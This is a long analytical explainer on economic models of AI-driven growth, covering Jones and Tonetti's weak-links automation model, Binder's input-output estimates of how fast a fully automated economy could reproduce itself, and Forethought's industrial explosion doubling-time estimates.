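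The second simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where their improvement outpaced people's by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In a revised version from May 2026, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth rises to 13%.

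The 2060 date is not a forecast, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice the long-run US rate. An economy that began to behave like the computer industry later would presumably reach the explosion later. The shape of the path is more informative than the date. In a simplified version of the equations that Jones and Tonetti use as a rough check, each doubling of output takes about 48% as long as the one before, so a four-year doubling would end almost two years before the first one-year doubling began. Even their explosive scenario is therefore a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

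Jones and Tonetti also give a rough rule for whether growth in the model feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ current output growth,

where x is the automation rate, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles down if it is below 1. (The rule applies when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it.) For the computer industry, x is about 4%, and Φ is about 2. For private business, x is 1.7%, and the rule gives

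(0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) ÷ 3% ≈ 1.

The historical pattern therefore puts Φ very close to the dividing line of 1. Jones and Tonetti's full calculation gives a Φ of 0.95, which leads to the long-run growth rate of 19%. If Φ were 0.90, the rate would be 9%, and at 1 it would have no limit. Small errors in Φ therefore greatly change the prediction for the distant future. The prediction of a slow start is more reliable, because growth changes very gradually when Φ is near 1.

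Jones doesn't conclude that slow growth would make AI safe, because the weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring some of its harms forward. Almost every task has to improve before output rises much, but breaking a single link can be enough to cause a disaster. For example, an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. This supports Kokotajlo's point that dangerous abilities could arrive well before fast growth.

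### How reliable the calibration is

The biggest weakness is the data on past automation. No official statistics record when machines took over each task, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. It estimated that machines did about 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

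The published ChatGPT instructions for motor vehicles refer to the fraction of farms that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. That slip may not have affected the answers, but errors in the dates would matter a great deal. If the true automation rate in private business was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between the rates of machine and human improvement would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Most past growth could then have come from sources other than automation. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary.

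The accounting also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people good at walking and seeing but not at multiplying large numbers, so arithmetic took people a lot of time and was automated early. The assumption is plausible, but they have not yet tested it. They chose the 0.5% rate of human improvement by introspection.

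The results also depend on σ. If σ is 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 removes 57% of TFP growth instead of 87%. If σ is 0.5, it removes 134%, which means that productivity would have fallen. The results have changed between versions too. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarises a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti attributed around half of past growth to automation. Their earlier draft put the extra income in 2060 at 19%, compared with 13% in March. The 87% figure is therefore provisional. But every version of the simulation based on past patterns starts slowly, because machines take over the remaining tasks at close to the historical rate.

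### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

The critics mostly accept the logic of weak links but doubt that the past is a good guide to how long they will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that nothing in the model is specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks at the same rate, whereas real companies would focus their research on the tasks that hold up the rest. Jones's own account supports this objection, since he points out that scarce links earn high returns. If one hard-to-automate task made up half of an industry's costs, a machine that could do it would be very valuable.

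A model with a single stock of ideas also leaves out AI research that speeds up further AI research, because improvements in AI have to raise the output of the whole economy before they lead to more ideas. AI research does have bottlenecks of its own, however. Coey adds that AI could make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, in which case parameters estimated from several decades of data would no longer hold.

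Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour. Because the model already lets machines replace people completely within a task, this would make a difference only if digital workers could do tasks that other machines can't, or if their numbers could grow faster. Another of his suggestions is that people and AI might do the hardest tasks together, which would speed up the human part of the work without removing it. He concedes that such changes are much easier to propose than to model.

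Peter McCluskey, who blogs at Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones mainly about dates. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because he thinks robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. He reads the scenario based on past patterns as putting that ability in the 2040s or later. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when what a system learned on one task began to help it with others. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect.

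McCluskey's evidence for cognitive work is stronger than his evidence for robots. He cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which show a rapid rise in the length of tasks AI can complete. He claims that the same pattern will hold for physical tasks, but those measurements don't establish this. He also cites research on robot dexterity and says ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 contest for driverless vehicles.

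McCluskey says that σ will stop mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is right about the brake in Jones and Tonetti's model, because a slow-growing human workforce can't hold output down if machines can do every task. But substitution would still matter for any other input in short supply. If energy became the weak link, as McCluskey thinks it might, growth would depend on how easily factories could manage with less of it.

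Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people may keep doing for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, running a kindergarten or rewiring an old building. McCluskey replies that only the tasks needed for expanding production matter for growth. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't separate those tasks from others, because it has one kind of output, which people consume, invest or spend on research. In the model, a shortage of kindergarten teachers therefore slows robot factories as much as it slows kindergartens. Trammell and Korinek's model separates machine-building from consumer goods, so such a shortage wouldn't slow the factories.

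*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Estimates of σ from historical data can't settle that disagreement, because they come from economies in which people did a large share of the work. For the part of the economy that makes machines, the more useful evidence is how much each machine can produce and which inputs it needs.

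## How fast a fully automated industrial economy could reproduce itself

Governments already collect much of this evidence in *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, show how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar of aluminium. As Binder recounts, the economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. He was right to within a couple of percentage points.

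Economists can combine these tables with data on each industry's equipment and buildings, and how fast they wear out, to calculate the *self-reproduction rate*. This is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

### An economy with two industries

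Suppose machines do all the work in an economy that has only steelworks and machinery plants. Each dollar of machinery contains 50 cents of steel. A steelworks needs $2 of machinery to produce $1 of steel a year, and a machinery plant needs $1 of machinery to produce $1 of machinery a year. All machinery wears out at 10% a year.

If the plants make $100 of machinery a year, they use $50 of steel. The steelworks then hold $100 of machinery and the machinery plants another $100. Of the year's new machinery, $20 replaces what has worn out, and the remaining $80 enlarges a stock of $200, so the economy grows by 40% a year. In one line,

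growth = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 2) − 0.1 = 0.4,

where the bracket adds up all the machinery behind each dollar of yearly machinery output, including the machinery in the steelworks.

The 40% growth rate depends on having the right mix of industries. With twice as many steelworks, the stock of machinery would be $300. Replacing the $30 that wears out each year would leave $70 of new machinery, which would enlarge the stock by only 23%. If every plant ran for twice as many hours, half the machinery could produce the same output, and growth would rise to 90%, provided that machines wear out with age and not with use.

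For hundreds of industries, write x for the list of their outputs. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The matrix A contains the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, B the capital it holds, and D the capital that wears out each year. Output therefore covers supplies, replacement and expansion. The equation can be rearranged as

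(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x,

where I is the identity matrix. This is an eigenvalue problem, which means finding a mix of outputs that the matrix on the left changes only in scale. When the industries all depend on one another, only one such mix has positive output everywhere, and its g is the highest rate the economy can sustain.

### The American figures

In the first part of the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries, using the 2017 tables and about $34 trillion of capital, including roads, water systems and public power networks. He assumes that machines can do all the work but that technology otherwise stays the same. The table gives his results as revised in May 2026. "Emergency use" means running plants around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance.

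| What the calculation includes | Growth with plants used as now | Growth in emergency use | Doubling time in emergency use | Growth with no stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years | 1.38 |
| Also robots and computers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 1.26 |
| Also dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years | 1.20 |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 |
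| Also consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 |

These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.85 multiplies output by 2.3 in a year. Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants at a level between emergency use and nonstop operation.

Having to build robots and computers slows growth only slightly because they replace so much paid work. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot body would cost $30,000. Working almost around the clock, it would do the work of about four people. If that work is paid at $30 an hour, the robot would repay its cost in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, the central estimate in a 2020 report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, one server could replace about 130 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would repay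 its cost in two and a half weeks.

However, Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power covers four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate in Binder's model falls by more than 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46, although he writes in his later essay that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. Output would still double in eighteen months.

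In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, up from about 1% today, and construction almost 20%, up from 5%. Robots would make up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, and there would be no childcare.

### Metals, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would push mines into poorer deposits. When an ore contains half as much metal, miners have to process about twice as much rock for the same amount of metal. Copper ore contained around 2% copper in 1900 and around 0.5% today. People have mined roughly 800 million tonnes of copper in all of history, and nearly all of it is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take about that much again.

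*The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that in an economy ten times as large, the poorest copper ore in use would contain about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, and iron, the main metal in a machine-building economy, is abundant. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

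Oil is a more serious problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that building today's capital took around 500 billion barrels. At that rate, quadrupling the capital stock would use up all the remaining oil, even if nobody burned any for other purposes. A single doubling would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels if we include the oil burned for transport and heat in the meantime.

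Natural gas could last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size, and coal could last much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. An electric economy avoids this but needs more capital for each unit of energy. With projected 2030 costs and plants in emergency use, Binder gets a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 with fossil fuels. Four hours of storage won't power a solar grid through the night, so the solar figure is probably too high.

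The 0.70 in the table of results therefore looks too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder reaches it by doubling the capital needed for mining and drilling, and he intends this doubling to cover the switch to a renewable grid as well. His separate estimates for electric economies are much lower, even before accounting for construction delays.

### Construction delays

A half-built factory ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing more of both. In an economy with one industry, a delay of T years between making a machine and using it reduces growth from g₀ to the value of g that solves

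g × e^(gT) = g₀.

If growth would be 0.80 without delay, a six-month delay lowers it to 0.59 and a two-year delay to 0.38.

Binder's full model assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders add materials gradually, the average wait is about half the construction time, so a six-month wait means a factory takes a year to build. Most factories today take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Longer delays would slow growth but not prevent it. In a version of the model without the extra mining costs and with slightly slower equipment deliveries, raising the average wait for buildings from six months to two years lowers the growth rate from 0.66 to 0.48.

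### How much people would reinvest

The calculations up to this point leave nothing for people to consume. To estimate how much they would want to, Binder uses a standard formula from economics,

growth = (g − ρ) ÷ η.

Here g is the growth rate with full reinvestment, ρ is the annual rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how strongly they prefer to keep consumption even over time. When η is higher, people who expect to be much richer soon save less, so growth is slower. Setting ρ at 0.10 and η at 1.5 closely reproduces Binder's results. With those values and g at 0.59, growth is about 0.32.

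A survey of more than 200 economists found an average η of 1.35. The most common answer was 1, which would raise growth to 0.49. People could also save much less. They now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. If they reinvested only a fifth of what was left after replacement, growth would be about 0.13, and output would double in around five years.

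In a rough calculation that applies the same delays and preferences to the electric economy with solar panels and batteries, the delays lower growth from 0.45 to about 0.40, and consumption lowers it further to about 0.20. Output then grows 22% a year and doubles every three and a half years, which is extraordinary by any past standard but below the 30% that usually counts as explosive. With an η of 1, output would grow 35% a year, so whether growth is explosive in this version depends on how much people save.

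Binder thinks competition would raise saving. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 0.80. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years. A country that feared its neighbour would have a strong reason not to fall behind, since factories that make machines can also make weapons. Competition between firms works similarly. Governments could agree to limit the race, but Binder argues such a deal would be hard to keep, because every country would have to join and any of them could become vastly richer by leaving.

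The pressure to compete is a reason to expect high saving in some places, but it doesn't determine the world average. People in many countries would have votes, pensions and claims on the profits, and they might prefer to spend more of the profits. Even in wartime, governments have had to leave people enough to live on.

### Production methods designed for robots

Binder's first calculation assumes the production methods that American firms used in 2017, when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. In later work, he asks how fast the economy could grow if firms chose methods suited to cheap robots. He estimates that, without new technology, the self-reproduction rate would be between 1 and 2 per year, so output would double every four to eight months.

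Part of the gain comes from getting rid of things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Together with faster construction, this gives a rate of 0.88. Shorter-lived equipment also helps. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine's share of the total work falls to about a thousandth of its original level after ten years, so it makes little sense to use extra steel to make the machine last thirty.

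Older production methods might suit a fully automated economy better than modern ones. American firms have spent seventy years replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed for each tonne of steel. In Binder's estimates, the self-reproduction rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If robots are cheap, a steel mill with fifty robots and little other equipment could be a better investment than one with five robots and far more machinery. Letting firms choose the best methods from several past decades, together with the other changes, raises the rate to between 1.7 and 1.8.

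This estimate is less reliable than the first one. Some of its limits on how cheaply firms could build equipment are engineering guesses from Claude, an AI model. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of depleting fossil fuels, so the range of four to eight months leaves out the largest physical obstacle in his earlier work.

### Energy as the tightest limit

An energy system can't grow faster than it produces the energy needed to build more of itself. If a solar farm takes a year to generate as much energy as went into making it, its growth rate can't exceed 1, however cheap everything else becomes. In general,

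g ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time.

Binder calculates a payback time of 1.6 years for an economy that runs on today's large solar farms, which limits growth to about 0.64 per year. Other constraints lower the limit to 0.48. An economy that uses fossil fuels and no longer builds anything for human workers could grow at 1.15 per year, or at about 1.5 if energy were free.

Much of a solar panel's weight helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder sketches a system designed to last one year, with thin plastic film that robots roll out across the ground, iron-air batteries for the night, and power lines 1,000 km long. In about ten days, it would generate as much energy as it took to make. Including the factories that make the parts and the time needed to build them, he estimates that the system could double in about 16 days. Other versions take 9 to 23 days, and transport delays could stretch the doubling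 time to a month.

This limit applies only to the energy system. The panels use a kind of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and researchers have tested a key battery material for hundreds of hours rather than a year. Chips and robots need longer supply chains than panels do, and Binder doesn't calculate how fast those could double. He shows that energy doesn't have to limit growth to one doubling a year forever, but he doesn't estimate how fast the whole economy could double.

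Construction delays also reduce how much better technology speeds up growth. In the formula for a single industry, if each machine takes six months to put to use, making machines ten times as productive raises the growth rate only about fourfold, from 0.59 to 2.4 per year. To double every few weeks, the economy would need much shorter delays as well as better machines.

### Estimates from factories and robots

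Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, uses simpler methods to estimate how fast robots and the factories that make them could double at first. It assumes today's physical technology but unlimited cheap AI to direct it. (An earlier stage, in which AI directs human workers, might raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over.)

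One method compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar write that American manufacturers produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2025), manufacturing corporations already held $1.17 trillion of plant and equipment in late 2000. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Capital Costs for Manufacturing* (2025) gives capital costs of $3.35 billion in 2022 for industrial machinery alone, more than the value the note gives for all of manufacturing. The slip doesn't change the result, because only the ratio matters. (The note also prints its formula upside down, but the calculation itself is the right way up.)

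On these figures, manufacturing capital takes 2.1 years to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as the doubling time. If factories reinvested their output continuously, growth would compound and doubling would take only 69% as long, or about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear. But manufacturers also depend on power stations and pipelines, which typically use much more capital for each dollar of value they add. The manufacturing ratio leaves out this capital, which Binder's tables include. Davidson and Hadshar reduce their figure to a year or less because they expect superhuman AI managers to make factories two to four times as productive.

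Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, as skilfully as the best workers, might produce six times as much, or $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robots are made in existing factories. Doubling their number would soon require new factories, which cost more when built very quickly. Davidson and Hadshar think these costs raise the doubling time to one or two years, and that cheap AI labour brings it back to about a year.

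Davidson and Hadshar trust this second method less. Their main text gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, so either figure would be a large acceleration. The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method, and all of these estimates rely on the value of today's capital and assume that machines can do the work.

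### How much the doublings could speed up

Manufacturing usually gets cheaper with experience. In the studies that Forethought collected, costs in most industries halved after one to ten doublings of production. For the economy as a whole, costs halved after about three doublings. Computer chips were an exception, at only a fifth of a doubling. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

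The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Doublings needed to reach one a month | Years needed | Doubling time after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 | less than a day |
| 3 | 11 | 4.5 | 1.5 months |
| 5 | 18 | 7.1 | 3.4 months |

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so there is enough energy for the number to double about 30 times, with a great deal of learning from production along the way.

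But robots also need mines, factories and power stations, and the world already has many of those. Five per cent of sunlight is about 10,000 terawatts, roughly 550 times the world's present energy use. That leaves room for about nine doublings of the whole economy, unless energy efficiency improves. If heavy industries had the average learning rate, they would be doubling every six weeks by the end of those doublings, not every few days. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

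### Comparisons with living things

Davidson and Hadshar use organisms to estimate how fast machines could ever reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. In ideal conditions, fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and can respond to their surroundings, so Davidson and Hadshar take doubling in days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. They expect this speed to require *nanotechnology*, very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Smaller things tend to be faster to build, partly because they have more surface area per gram through which to take in materials.

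A commenter on *the industrial explosion*, a forum copy of the note, expected doubling in days or weeks to be a lower bound on the speed, and saw no reason why evolution would have found the fastest design. The objection is fair, because an animal that doubles in days proves that such speed is possible, but flies and rats don't rule out something faster.

The comparison is also too generous because laboratory fruit flies have food, warmth and oxygen supplied to them. They don't have to mine metal, build power stations or double their whole supply chain every few days. Lichens, which live on bare rock and air, often grow only a few millimetres a year. Binder adds that fast-growing algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or send power over long distances.

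Nanotechnology would be subject to some of the same physical limits. Batteries would still store energy in chemical bonds, and cables would still lose some of the power they carry, however small the machines that built them. Binder concludes that a nanotechnological economy would still take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country. One that did everything locally might expand its energy supply in several days. These comparisons make very fast replication plausible for some future technology, but they are little evidence of when anyone could build it.

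### Dollar figures and broad industries

Input-output tables measure steel and machinery in dollars, and prices would change enormously in an automated economy, but price changes alone don't affect the calculated growth rate as long as each industry makes a single product. Suppose the price of steel in the two-industry example rises by half. Each dollar of machinery now contains 75 cents of steel, but each dollar of steel needs only $1.33 of machinery. The bracket in the formula is still 1 + 0.75 × 1.33 = 2, and growth is still 40%.

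Combining different products into one industry can distort the estimate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* checks its result on 18 rich countries but divides each economy into only 45 industries. The American rate with free labour and normal working hours falls from 0.61 to 0.54 when calculated this way. The average is also 0.54 without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable, and Germany has the lowest rate, at 0.39. The result therefore doesn't depend on anything peculiar to American industry, though Binder found no reliable figures for China.

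Chips are the most worrying case. American capital data cover only about 70 broad groups, so the model gives a chip factory the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of its group. Advanced chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world, and they depend on specialised machines that few companies can make. Semiconductors also account for about half the value of an AI data centre.

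Binder doubts that chips would limit growth in an economy that had already adjusted, because data centres would make up a small part of its output and firms could start building early to allow for long lead times. Less advanced chips would also be easier to make in large numbers. But Binder accepts that a shortage could be hidden inside a larger industry. In his case with tenfold costs, growth falls to 0.46, which gives some idea of the damage, but this case can't represent a machine that nobody can make faster at any price.

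### Who would want so much output

If people remain in control, growth depends on demand for what the factories make. Demand isn't much of a constraint for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, or about seven years at his growth rate with consumption included.

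After that, growth would need a different reason. States might build weapons without limit, and owners of capital might have large projects of their own. Machines outside human control wouldn't need customers. But if most people were satisfied and their governments didn't fear one another, output could level off long before minerals or sunlight ran out. The input-output tables don't show which would happen, because von Neumann's equation doesn't include consumers.

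### Possibility and likelihood

All these estimates assume that machines can do the work. *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. This is mostly right about physical capacity, since even the slow electric version, with ordinary saving, grows about seven times as fast as the world economy now. But the low-saving and satisfied-consumer cases show that growth could also be slow under full automation if people chose that.

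Binder's calculation requires machines to automate only the industries that produce goods, such as mining, construction and manufacturing, but this is still a demanding condition. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a stricter one, that AI systems could keep their power plants running and make new chips from mined quartz if every human died. The speaker expects this to be "a pretty late milestone". If so, the economy could already have changed a great deal by the time Binder's calculation applied.

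The writer Vasco Grilo commented, in introducing a repost of *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The input-output data support that judgement. They are strong evidence that existing production methods could double physical output every one to four years without human labour, but much weaker evidence for doublings in months or weeks. They contain no information about when robots will be able to run a mine or wire a factory. The growth rates also apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's has too few machine tools and almost no general-purpose robots.

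## How long the automated economy would take to build

Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today, compared with 17% in the fastest-growing economy that Binder calculates. To reach that share without shrinking anything else, machinery plants would have to double their output a little over four times. The industries that would supply them with machine tools, metal and new buildings are also too small, and the economy's many shops, offices and hospitals cannot produce any of these. Even with full automation, output would therefore grow well below its maximum rate at first and speed up as the mix of industries changed.

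### Seeding an automated sector

Binder begins with a simplified case in which investors build a separate automated sector, where robots make more robots and more factories. The rest of the economy stays the same size and supplies this sector with a share s of its yearly output, Y. The automated sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital, K, grows at the self-reproduction rate g, plus whatever the investors add:

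dK/dt = gK + sY.

If the sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. If it needs k dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, this happens when K = kY, which takes

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × k/s) years.

The table uses a k of 3 and a g of 0.59, Binder's rate for plants in emergency use with construction delays.

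| Share of output invested in the automated sector | Years until total output doubles |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 |
| 10% | 5.0 |
| 1% | 8.8 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 |

Investing one-hundredth as much delays the doubling by less than eight years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output. Its long-run growth rate is g, regardless of how much investors put in.

The share of output they invest matters a great deal at first. After one year, total output is up by 4.5% if they invest 10% of it, but by less than 0.05% if they invest 0.1%. If they invest 10%, total output grows by about 5%, 8%, 13%, 21% and 31% in the first five years. Growth is similar in years nine to thirteen if they invest 0.1%, at about 5%, 8%, 14%, 22% and 32%. Low investment therefore delays the rise by about eight years but hardly changes its shape. Halving g has a more lasting effect. With 10% invested,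 total output then takes 7.8 years to double for the first time instead of 5.0, and every later doubling is slower too.

The k of 3, roughly the ratio of capital to annual output in today's American economy, is a cautious assumption. A sector that grows at a rate of 0.59 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 59 cents a year for each dollar of capital, but a k of 3 implies only 33 cents. A k of about 1.7 would be consistent with that growth rate, and it shortens the estimated build time from five years to four.

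However, the formula overstates the available supplies because it assumes that the old economy can provide whatever the automated sector needs to buy. Binder treats the share of American GDP that goes into physical capital, about 13%, as a rough upper limit on s, but that figure includes houses, which a robot factory can't use.

### Seventy-one industries at once

Binder's fuller model deals with this problem by tracking 71 American industries separately. In it, a planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and what new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its existing capacity allows, and every new machine or building takes materials that something else could have used. Binder assumes that people keep consuming what they do today and that foreign trade stays at its present level. He also assumes that robots and AI can do all the work from the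 first day, but that production methods don't improve.

The planner's final goal makes little difference. According to a result called the turnpike theorem, an economy with a distant goal should spend most of the time with the mix of industries that grows fastest, and turn towards the goal only near the end, much as drivers on a long journey go out of their way to join a motorway. The model therefore moves quickly towards machinery, metals and construction.

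Machinery and metal production double within months, because today's output is tiny compared with what rapid growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the four industries Binder highlights. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is little slack to redirect, and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything else uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

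| Scenario, with no construction delays | Years until utilities double | Until they quadruple | Until they reach eight times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants used as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computers at their estimated cost, plants used as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same costs, plants in emergency use | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Energy output can't double within two years even in the fastest case, in which people reinvest everything beyond today's consumption. Later doublings are quicker because by then the economy has nearly the right mix. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants are in emergency use. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

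Construction delays and ordinary saving rates make the first doubling take longer. The saving rate here is the maximum share of output that people invest, and they invest less if investing that much would reduce today's consumption.

| Saving rate | Utilities double with no delay | With an average delay of six months | With an average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
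| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |

With 50% saving and a six-month delay, the second doubling takes only another 2.3 years. This matches Binder's August 2026 account, in which electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Saving more than about 70% doesn't help, because machinery and construction firms can't expand fast enough to use the money.

In comments on its note, Forethought acknowledged that its doubling times assume people reinvest all output, and that they would be five times as long if people kept reinvesting only 20%. In Binder's model, low saving slows the first doubling less. With 20% saving and no delays, utilities double in under six years, compared with 2.4 years at the highest saving rates. Early on, a shortage of the right factories limits growth however much people save.

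Binder finds that recycling unneeded buildings and equipment for their parts would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it is housing, shops and hospitals that people still use. Forethought expects more from existing factories, which could switch to making robots before anyone had to build new ones. Both claims can be right, because robots are a small part of the economy and a few converted car plants could multiply their number quickly. Converting existing buildings could not provide a large supply of electricity.

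The model's timetable depends on a planner who makes no mistakes and knows from the start that rapid growth is coming. Real investors would need time to believe it, and early automated building sites would probably be slow. But by the time AI could do all the work, firms might already have spent years building robots and power stations, which would shorten the wait. Binder doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

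### Prices would rise first

Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because demand for machinery would jump while supply couldn't grow for months or years. Investors would outbid other buyers for machine tools and builders, and idle factories would reopen. Factory employment might even rise while the boom lasted.

A rush of spending can produce much more revenue long before it produces many more goods. The 2026 market for computer chips is a small example. According to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, chip sales have grown so fast mainly because prices have risen, and the market is growing by only 11% a year in constant dollars. Sales of chip-making equipment are also growing slowly. The example is imperfect because TechInsights attributes only part of the price rise to shortages.

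### The stage before robots

Before there are many robots, AI could raise physical output by telling people what to do. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI could correct mistakes as they happen, redesign the process and coordinate thousands of people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in a note for Forethought that this could raise physical output about tenfold. In their estimate, workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive, and twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over the office jobs. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down to ten.

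The evidence for each factor is weak. The factor of two for workers is based partly on American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, but pay also varies with location and danger. It is also based on studies of how much output differs between workers in the same firm. In one, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar assume a normal distribution and place the best workers three standard deviations above the mean, which gives 1.6 times the average. A second study gives 1.9. A commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's note objected that the best workers may be much further ahead than a normal distribution allows, which would make the gain larger. However, instructions through an earpiece can't supply some of what makes these workers better, such as strength or years of practice.

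For firms, Davidson and Hadshar use three studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. Good firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and AI advice can't supply equipment. Good firms also tend to employ better workers, so multiplying the worker and firm factors probably counts some of the same advantage twice. Davidson and Hadshar cite no study for the doubling of the workforce and say only that it could easily happen.

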